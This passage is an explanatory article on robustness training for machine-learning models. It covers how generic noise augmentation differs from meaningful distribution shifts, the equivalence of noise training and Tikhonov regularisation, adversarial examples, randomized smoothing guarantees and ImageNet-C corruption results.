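# Generic Noise and Meaningful Shifts in Robustness Training

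## What separates generic noise from a meaningful shift?

Robustness training methods aim to keep a machine-learning model accurate when its inputs differ from its training examples. The easiest of these methods randomly alter the training data. Engineers add speckle to photographs, misspell words, push simulated robots or rescale the simulator's physics, and train the model to produce the right output despite these changes. They can do this knowing almost nothing about the conditions the model will face in use, but the changes may not resemble those conditions.

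Suppose engineers train an image classifier on speckled photographs, then use it on photographs of the same objects in falling snow or from a new angle. Speckle changes each pixel separately and leaves outlines in place, while snow covers whole patches of the object and a new angle moves all its outlines. Training on speckle might help with snow if the model has learned to rely on large shapes instead of fine texture, but it might have learned only to filter out speckle. People handle such changes easily. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival. Their networks failed to generalise even between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored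 at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount.

### Two distributions

The *training distribution*, P_train, is the probability distribution that the training examples come from, each example being an input x with its correct answer y. The *deployment distribution*, P_deploy, is the one the model meets in use. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's output f(x) is, and the expected loss is its average over a distribution:

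L_train(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_train

L_deploy(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_deploy

Ordinary training reduces L_train, but users care about L_deploy. If the training and deployment distributions are the same, a low loss on fresh data from the training distribution is good evidence of a low loss in use, but if they differ, it may be no evidence.

A *shift* is a difference between the two distributions. A *perturbation* is a change that an engineer deliberately makes to an input, an environment or a model's internal values during training or testing. *Clean data* come from the same source as the ordinary training set and have no added perturbations.

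*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) treats each input as the product of a set of attributes. For a mammogram, one attribute is whether the tissue is cancerous and another is which hospital took the picture. A shift changes how often the attributes occur, or how they combine, while the process that turns attributes into images stays the same. A *meaningful shift* is then a change in attributes that matter to the task, either because they alter the right answer or because they alter how the evidence for it looks. Examples include changes in weather, wording or a robot's payload, or a tool that stops working. A *generic perturbation* is one that an engineer picks without knowing which attributes will vary in deployment or what the inputs mean.

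### How much a perturbation assumes

Independent random noise assumes the least. The engineer chooses a strength σ, draws a random vector δ with that standard deviation in every pixel, and trains on x + δ with the old answer y. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write the objective as an expected loss with a second average over the noise:

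L_noise(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_train and δ from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

*Adversarial training* replaces the average over δ with a maximum. The engineer fixes a radius ε and trains on the most harmful change of at most that size. The permitted inputs form a *norm ball*, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, with the same distance formula applied in every direction. This takes much more computation than training on random noise but hardly any more knowledge of deployment. It also assumes that no change inside the ball alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this assumption can fail badly. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of exactly the same Euclidean size as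 adding noise too faint to see. A better distance formula is not an easy fix, because they prove that constructing one that always places inputs of the same class nearer than inputs of another class is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Another problem, noted by Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, is that most pixel changes of bounded size produce images that a deployed system is very unlikely to meet, whereas darkening one connected region so that a table becomes longer produces a plausible one.

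More informed engineers list what could vary, such as brightness, rotation or floor friction, and draw random values from guessed ranges. Domain randomisation does this to train robots across many varied simulators. The engineer has to get the list right as well as the ranges, because anything missing from the list never varies in training.

The most informed perturbations copy the deployment conditions. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) build a separate model for each application of how its inputs go wrong, for example through measurement error or faulty data processing. Each model is a probability density over perturbations, which can differ between inputs. They use it to test predictions, not to train, and it suits only inputs with few dimensions because it needs many random samples. One of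 their cases is a classifier that predicts fog at an airport.

The difference between generic noise and a meaningful shift is one of degree, and it depends on the task. Pixel noise is generic for a classifier that will face snow, but it is a meaningful shift for one that will use a cheap camera in poor light. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists noise, blur and pixelation among the ordinary results of sensor damage. An engineer who measures a sensor's noise and trains on it is therefore modelling deployment, even if the code looks the same as generic noise augmentation. Wiles and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task when they trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Randomly altering colours was essential on two sets of synthetic 3D scenes but harmful on images of cells. In their account, augmentation helped when it reproduced real variation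 in an attribute.

### Staying the same and changing

A robust model should change its output when, and only when, the meaning of its input changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued early on, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that deep networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to a wide range of relevant ones.

Training on noise addresses only the demand for sameness. In L_noise every perturbed input keeps its old answer y, so the added examples never include one where the perturbation has made a different answer correct. A model that ignored its input altogether would satisfy the demand for sameness perfectly. What prevents this is the need to tell the training classes apart, but that pressure reaches only as far as the differences that the training data contain. *Over-invariance* is the failure that can result: the output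 does not change when a change in the input should change it. (*DivIL* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for training penalties that aim to remove unreliable features and remove useful ones as well.)

Tramèr and colleagues measured over-invariance on handwritten digits. They altered images by a few dozen pixels, enough to turn a 3 into a 5, and kept the ones that human judges read as a different digit. An ordinary network's labels matched the judges' on 80% of these images. Five networks made robust to small changes matched on between 27% and 58%, though all six scored 99% on unaltered digits.

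Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, ran a more recent experiment without human judges. They trained a network to find minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a graph. Attaching an extra piece to a graph by a single link provably leaves the right answer for the original links unchanged. Attaching it by two links can change the answer, and a conventional algorithm confirms when it does. Dong and Qin trained the network to ignore single-link attachments. Its mistaken reactions to them fell from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method, with accuracy on unedited graphs essentially unchanged. But the network also reacted less often to two-link attachments that did change the answer, with the rate falling from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.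 Adding correctly labelled single-link examples, with no explicit penalty for changing the output, was enough to lower this rate to 76.9%.

The loss was easy to miss because the trained network still reacted about 99.5% of the time when Dong and Qin changed the answer in another way, by lowering the weight of an existing link. The loss showed up only when an answer-changing edit looked like the training edits. This is a reason to be careful with contrast sets, collections of test examples that people have minimally edited so that the right answer changes, because a good score proves little if the edits look nothing like the training perturbations. The loss was also avoidable on this task. Running the conventionally trained network separately on each tightly connected part of the graph removed the mistaken reactions and left the correct ones at 98.1%.

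Neither experiment used plain random noise, which is probably less dangerous in this respect because it will almost never turn a 3 into a 5. Random noise becomes riskier as it gets stronger. For example, an inspection model won't learn to detect hairline cracks if noise hides them in every training image.

### One model, three kinds of training

To find out whether generic training protects against a particular shift, an experimenter needs three copies of one model, alike in architecture, training time and amount of data. One copy trains on clean data, one on data with the generic perturbation, and one on data from the shift itself. All three then take the same test, on fresh data from the shift. Call their scores B (baseline), G (generic) and T (targeted). The *share of the attainable gain* is

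(G − B) / (T − B)

This ratio was devised for the present question and is not a standard statistic in robustness research. With invented scores of B = 40, G = 46 and T = 70, generic training gains 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. If T were 47, the same 6 points would be 86% of the possible gain. G − B is 6 in both cases, so it is a poor guide by itself. Research on whether weak models can supervise strong ones already uses a ratio of this form. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues, which divides the gain from weak supervision by the gain from training on correct answers.

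The test has to be the same for all three copies because some data are harder than others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of a model that learns to find wheat heads in European fields and is then used in North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, scores will be lower there even for a model trained on it, and comparing European scores with North American ones would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the shift. Measuring T is often the hard part because it takes plenty of labelled data from the shift. For four of its datasets, *WILDS* instead mixes some of that data into the training set, which may understate T because the model has to fit both distributions. On the wheat task, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3, and the one trained without the shifted data scored 49.6.

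One study of noise inside a network comes close to the full comparison. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) retrained the later layers of a small clothing-image classifier while adding noise to the values in an earlier layer. They compared no noise, unstructured noise, and noise of equal overall strength shaped by measurements of how a given change, such as snow, moved those values. The accuracies below come from the paper, and the shares are calculated from them.

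| Change at test | No noise (B) | Unstructured noise (G) | Noise shaped on the change (T) | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% | 48% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% | 6% |
| Snow | 50% | 49% | 79% | −3% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% | −48% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% | no meaning |

Training with unstructured noise achieved about half of the available gain against impulse noise, which is itself scattered pixel damage. It achieved almost none of the gain against snow and rotation, and it made performance worse under changed brightness. The share is meaningless in the elastic row because targeted training produced no gain there. T is also only a proxy, because these networks never trained on snowy or rotated pictures. Training on them directly would probably raise T and move the shares for snow and rotation even closer to zero.

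If the test shift is the noise the model trained with, the generic copy and the targeted copy are the same model, so G equals T and the share is 100% whatever the model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues show how misleading a score on the training noise can be. Their networks scored above 70% on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise when they trained directly on it, but only 11% to 14% when they trained on eight other kinds of image, including the other of these two noises. Guessing gives about 6%.

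Researchers therefore keep some kinds of perturbation, called *held-out perturbation families*, out of training and use them only for testing. This is an improvement, but a held-out family may still resemble the training noise. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports that perceptual similarity between training augmentations and test damage strongly predicts the error. So a gain on any fixed corruption benchmark, a test set of programmed damage such as blur and fog, may not extend to dissimilar damage.

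Robustness gained from training on noise does sometimes transfer to other kinds of corruption. When Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of Gaussian noise and left half of each training batch clean, accuracy also rose on unseen corruptions other than noise. They object that Geirhos and colleagues used vastly stronger noise than they did.

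## What does adding noise during training do to a model?

Adding noise to training inputs makes a model less sensitive to changes in its inputs. Small noise has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss, and the formula for the penalty shows which sensitivities the noise reduces. The noise reduces sensitivity to useful features as well as useless ones, so how much it helps after a meaningful shift depends on which features are easier to distinguish from the noise.

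### A penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty for squared loss. Take a model f with a single numerical output, and add to its input x a random vector δ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². When δ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the new output:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x) + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input value, and the matrix H(x) of second derivatives describes how the gradient itself changes. Now subtract the right answer y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of δ vanish because the noise has mean zero, and each squared entry of δ averages σ². Ignoring higher powers of σ,

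E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H(x)

where ‖∇f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes and tr H(x) is the sum of the second derivatives along each input. (Bishop's printed formula has half this coefficient on the last term, which looks like a slip and makes no difference to the argument.)

Bishop then drops the last term. The function with the lowest squared loss is the average of y at each x, and a flexible model trained with small noise ends up within order σ² of it. At the minimum the last term is therefore only of order σ⁴, which leaves

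L_noise(f) ≈ L_train(f) + σ² E[‖∇f(x)‖²]

Steep functions pay a large penalty and smooth ones a small one. Statisticians call this kind of smoothness penalty Tikhonov regularisation.

Training with noise is not exactly equivalent to adding a gradient penalty. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, recount An's 1996 objection that noise also adds a term depending on the model's remaining errors. The objection is correct. Even if that term is almost zero at the best fit, it can still move the best fit, because the position of a minimum depends on how each term changes as the model changes. Suppose the right answer is y = x² and the inputs lie evenly along a line. Training with noise of variance σ² gives x² + σ², while the corresponding gradient penalty gives x² + 2σ², so the two methods smooth the curve by different amounts.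 The noise result fits what Reed, Marks and Oh found in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (1992), that noise training effectively fits the target function convolved with the noise density.

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the problem disappears. The gradient is the weight vector w and the second derivatives are zero, so

E[(w·(x + δ) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

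holds exactly, however strong the noise. This is ridge regression, ordinary linear regression with a charge on squared weights, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) already treats the equivalence as well known. Some of it survives in richer models. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) studies a network with a fixed random first layer. With enough noisy copies of the data, Gaussian noise there has the same effect as changing the network's activation function and adding a weighted ridge penalty.

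Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. For a two-class model with a logistic output, Bishop's formula for this case can be rewritten as a penalty of ½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where p is the predicted probability of one class and a is the score that the model converts into that probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so the penalty for the same slope is about 25 times as large in the first case.

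### The shape of the noise

Independent noise of equal strength penalises sensitivity equally in every input direction. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the same calculation gives the penalty ∇fᵀΣ∇f, which is large only where the model is sensitive in directions in which the noise varies. This helps explain why shaped noise did so much better than unstructured noise in Preble and colleagues' experiment.

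The principle also applies to noise inside a network, for which *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives a Tikhonov penalty on first derivatives. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) chooses the noise's spatial correlation based on explicit requirements, but choosing it well still takes some idea of which variation matters.

Noise with a nonzero mean has an additional effect. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) that hits each pixel with probability q moves a pixel of value x towards mid-grey by q(½ − x) on average. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, show that the loss then gains a term q(½ − x)·∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They interpret this term as a penalty on the size of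 the gradient. This overstates the case, because the term can be negative. To first order, it has the same effect as training on a copy of the image with its contrast lowered by a fraction q. The expansion is also only a rough approximation at their strongest setting, where noise replaces 65% of the pixels.

Wiemann and colleagues got modest gains from noise when they further trained two networks that had already learned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added noise on one of every five passes through the data. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects, impulse noise cut the error of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 63.2% to 61.8%. Gaussian noise cut the error of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 55.9% to 53.8%. Impulse noise worked better for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise for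 the transformer, and both networks also made fewer errors on clean photographs. Wiemann and colleagues think most of the benefit comes from the noise helping the optimiser escape poor solutions. If they are right, the penalty formula explains only part of what noise does in practice, and a gain on shifted data is weak evidence that the noise resembled the shift.

Bishop's derivation also assumes noise of finite variance. Yuan and colleagues trained models on alpha-stable noise, a family that includes the Gaussian as well as heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. Training on Gaussian noise helped less against heavy-tailed noise than training on heavy-tailed noise did. Models trained on heavy-tailed noise also generally did at least as well as Gaussian-trained models on clean data and Gaussian noise.

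### Large features survive, small ones fade

A *spurious feature* predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift, while a *core feature* still does. Noise would protect against the shift if it made the model depend less on the spurious feature and more on the core one. A linear model with two inputs is enough to work out when this happens.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is y + e, where e is an unavoidable measurement error with mean zero and variance s². The spurious feature is 2y in training, and the shift reverses it to −2y. Train a linear model on both with squared loss, adding independent noise of variance σ² to each. With weights w_c on the core feature and w_s on the spurious one, the expected loss is

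(w_c + 2w_s − 1)² + w_c²(s² + σ²) + w_s²σ²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives weights in the ratio w_c : w_s = σ² : 2(s² + σ²). Without noise, the core feature gets no weight because the spurious one predicts y perfectly. Adding noise gives the core feature some weight, but after the shift the mean prediction is y(w_c − 2w_s), which is proportional to y(−4s² − 3σ²) and so has the wrong sign at every noise level.

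Training with noise can lower the loss without fixing the failure. With s² = σ² = 1, the weights are 1/11 and 4/11. On shifted data without added noise, the model trained with noise has a mean squared error of about 2.7, compared with 4 for the model trained on clean data. Its error is lower because its predictions are closer to zero, but on average they still have the wrong sign.

Now put noise of variance t² on the spurious feature alone. The mean prediction after the shift becomes proportional to y(t² − 4s²), and it is right once t² exceeds 4s². This takes knowledge of which feature will fail. Equal noise can also work, if the sizes are the other way round:

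| Core feature | Spurious feature before and after the shift | Training noise | Mean prediction after the shift, up to a positive factor | Right when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + e | 2y, then −2y | σ² on both | y(−4s² − 3σ²) | never |
| y + e | 2y, then −2y | t² on the spurious feature only | y(t² − 4s²) | t² > 4s² |
| 2y + e | y, then −y | σ² on both | y(3σ² − s²) | σ² > s²/3 |

More generally, if the core feature is ay + e and the spurious one changes from by to −by, equal noise gives a mean prediction proportional to y[(a² − b²)σ² − b²s²]. Equal noise can correct the sign only if the core feature is the larger one (a > b), because it separates the features only by size, hiding the smaller one first.

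"Larger" here depends on the units. Engineers often rescale each input to the same variance before training. In this model, part of the core feature's variance is measurement error, so rescaling always leaves the spurious feature with the larger signal. Equal noise added after rescaling therefore never corrects the sign.

In images, a feature's size also depends on how many pixels carry it. If the noise is independent across pixels, its average over 100 pixels has a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in a single pixel. Pixel noise should therefore hide fine texture before it hides a large outline, which helps if texture is the spurious feature. It should do little to hide a spurious background. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, for example, the grass may cover more pixels than the cow.

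The same consideration applies to medical images. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, propose adding Gaussian, speckle, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise to chest X-rays so that a classifier separating COVID-19 from other pneumonia will work better at hospitals outside its training set. On the two-feature account, this is promising if a hospital's equipment leaves faint traces in its images and the disease leaves larger marks, but much less so if the hospital's images have a large bright label in the corner.

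### Why random noise seldom finds the worst direction

A model can withstand strong random noise and still fail on a tiny change chosen to mislead it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), explains this by the distance from a typical image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The boundary is far away in most random directions but very close in a few.

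For a linear classifier, the gap between adversarial and random changes follows from the number of input values, d. If the boundary is at distance r from the input, an adversary can reach it with a change of length r by moving straight towards it. A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. Only about 1/√d of its length lies along the line to the boundary, so a random change has to be about √d times as long. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

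Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several deep networks. They also analysed a mixed case, in which an adversary can search for the worst change only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m), so an adversary with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too small to see. So a disturbance can be mostly random and still be far more harmful than pure noise.

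The exact factor depends on how often random noise must cause an error. Causing errors 1% of the time takes much less noise than causing an error in a typical direction, and for a linear boundary, the factor at that 1% rate is √d/2.33. In a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change. The formula gives about 21.

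### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

These two kinds of failure turn out to be closely connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the linear case. If a linear classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each value, then its nearest error lies at distance

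−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of 1% at that distance therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how far they depart from the formula. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the network got 1% of copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. For the noisy copies themselves, a theorem guarantees that at least half lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the model, and no shape of error region can push that distance beyond what a flat boundary gives. The one clear exception to the general pattern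 was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small worst-case changes without improving on noise.

The formula also shows why noise training is a slow way to remove adversarial examples. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate in noise has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Training does not come close to that error rate on natural images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on fresh images with the same noise. Noise training still improved resistance to adversarial changes, but by less than adversarial training did.

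Training with noise can do much better on a simpler problem. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a controlled visual task with a known true boundary and practically unlimited training data. An ordinary network still had adversarial errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Restricting the search for errors to images the task could produce removed 90% of them, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary. Ordinary training apparently leaves the network's behaviour almost unconstrained just outside the range of real images, and noise supplies examples there.

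These findings concern small changes and noise, and Ford and colleagues found that other shifts behave differently. They trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise and compared it with an ordinary one on programmed damage, averaging accuracy over five levels of severity:

| Damage at test | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
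| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Lower contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The sensitivity penalty may explain the losses on fog and contrast. Both corruptions make every pattern in the image fainter, which leaves less usable signal for a model that has learned to respond weakly to faint patterns.

Even on Gaussian noise, the advantage of noise training shrank from 27.2 percentage points to 3.7 when Ford and colleagues repeated the test on the benchmark's published files, in which JPEG compression has slightly altered the noisy pictures. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy dropped from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Much of what the network had learned was evidently specific to noise that was independent from pixel to pixel.

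### What a guarantee from noise covers

Noise can also give a mathematical guarantee if the engineer uses it when the model makes predictions as well as during training. In randomized smoothing, a base classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and the system returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, greater than one half, then no change to the input shorter than

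R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The distance is Euclidean, so the guarantee covers a norm ball.

The proof uses the same flat boundary as before. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same vector. Among all classifiers that give a fraction p of the original cloud the winning label, the one most vulnerable to this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to it, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's original centre. When the centre reaches that boundary, half of the copies lie on each side and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, the winning label still has a majority. The bound is the best possible from p alone, since for any longer move some classifier with the same p would change its answer.

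Smoothing is useful only if the base classifier has been trained with noise. Very noisy photographs look so different from clean ones that a network that has never seen them will not label them consistently. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, they could certify correct answers within a radius of 3 for 12% of images, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) proved related guarantees for networks that add noise at an inner layer when predicting, and found the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

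The radius is small compared with everyday changes to an image. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Adding 0.01 to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it so little that hardly anyone would notice. But it moves the image 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is almost seven times the radius. Even with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies that all agree, the largest radius Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8, slightly less than that distance.

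A change outside the guarantee may still do no harm. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network was as accurate on brightened images as the ordinary one, although it had learned almost nothing about brightness from the noise. At σ = 0.25, the change in such an image's average brightness from independent noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.0006, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. A uniform increase of 0.01 is more than 15 times that, so training on noise effectively never includes one.

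A guarantee against brightening requires noise in brightness. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) randomise a few parameters that control an image's colour, or its brightness and saturation, and measure the size of a shift in those parameters instead of in pixels. For colour changes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the parameters, they prove that a shift of average size ε can lower the smoothed model's accuracy by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. An average shift half as large as σ can therefore lower accuracy by no more than about 20 percentage points, however far the images move in pixel distance. The method requires someone to choose the parameters beforehand and write down how they act on an image. Kumar and colleagues do this for colour and lighting, and leave harder cases such as weather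 to future work.

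## Does training on noise protect image classifiers from other kinds of damage?

Training on noise protects image classifiers from some other kinds of damage, especially pixelation, compression and other changes to fine detail. It does little against snow, and it can make a classifier worse in fog or at low contrast. Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Several of its tests resemble noise, so a good average score can make the protection look broader than it is.

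### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the photographs that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers and damaged them by program in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, and shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
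- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital damage: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Researchers usually report either the average accuracy over all of them or the *mean corruption error* (mCE). For each corruption c, the mCE compares a model's error rates E at the five severities s with those of AlexNet, a much older network:

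CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A lower mCE may only mean that the model is a better classifier in general. ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a second score from the extra errors that the damage causes. On that score, ResNet was less robust than AlexNet.

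Every corruption counts equally, so the three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the average. A method that raised accuracy on those three by 30 points and changed nothing else would raise the average by 6 points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions and asked anyone who did to report it. They allowed training on other distortions and gave uniform noise as an example, which looks a lot like the Gaussian noise in the test.

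### Why two early studies disagreed

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues compared how well networks and people recognize distorted pictures. The volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of 16 classes, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the same classes, one network for each kind of distortion. Each network beat the volunteers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. On the other distortions, the training sometimes helped a little and sometimes made performance worse.

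Training on eight kinds of image at once did not solve the problem either. It achieved at most about an eighth of the attainable gain on the noise left out of training.

Two years later Rusak and colleagues got a much better result. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%). On the 12 corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

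Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. The ten-point gain on ImageNet-C is an average across distortions, and about three-fifths of it comes from the three kinds of noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues looked at each untrained distortion separately. But averaging cannot explain all of the disagreement, because training on Gaussian noise also raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%, and impulse noise is the colour version of the salt-and-pepper noise on which Geirhos and colleagues' networks did so poorly.

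The strength of the noise probably matters more. Geirhos and colleagues replaced an average of 44% of the pixels, and up to 95%, with salt-and-pepper noise. Before adding uniform noise, they converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%. A network trained on such strong noise may learn features that work only with that kind of noise. In Rusak and colleagues' training, such features would have raised the loss on the clean half of each batch.

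The starting point matters too. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a network with noise from scratch, as Geirhos and colleagues had done, than when they fine-tuned an already trained one. Neither study changed these factors one at a time under the other's conditions, so the size of each effect remains unknown.

Training on noise closer to the test noise did not help with other damage. Rusak and colleagues trained another network at exactly the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, all weaker than 0.5. It did better than the network trained at 0.5 on the three kinds of noise, but worse on the other 12 corruptions (45.2% compared with 47.1%).

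### Which frequencies noise disturbs

The gains from noise training vary widely between corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this variation. An image can be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies form fine texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but independent pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides the weaker high frequencies first.

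A network that trains on noise should learn to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. That helps when the damage mostly affects fine detail. Fog and lower contrast mostly alter the broad patterns, so they should hurt this network more than one trained without noise.

An ordinary network can use both low and high frequencies, because both are useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with only the low frequencies left, which look like blobs of colour, and still got more than 30% accuracy. With only the high frequencies left, which people can barely see, accuracy exceeded 50%.

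To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to each test image, at the same overall strength each time. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

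They also measured how much of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies:

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here C(x) is the damaged image, and H keeps only the high frequencies. Noise training tended to help more when this fraction was larger.

The table gives percentage accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption in both studies, first for an ordinary ResNet-50 and then for one trained on Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues could not run three of the corruptions.

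| Damage at test | Rusak and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 → 58 | 45 → 70 |
| Shot noise | 27 → 59 | 43 → 68 |
| Impulse noise | 24 → 57 | 42 → 68 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 → 38 | 42 → 52 |
| Pixelation | 45 → 55 | 58 → 62 |
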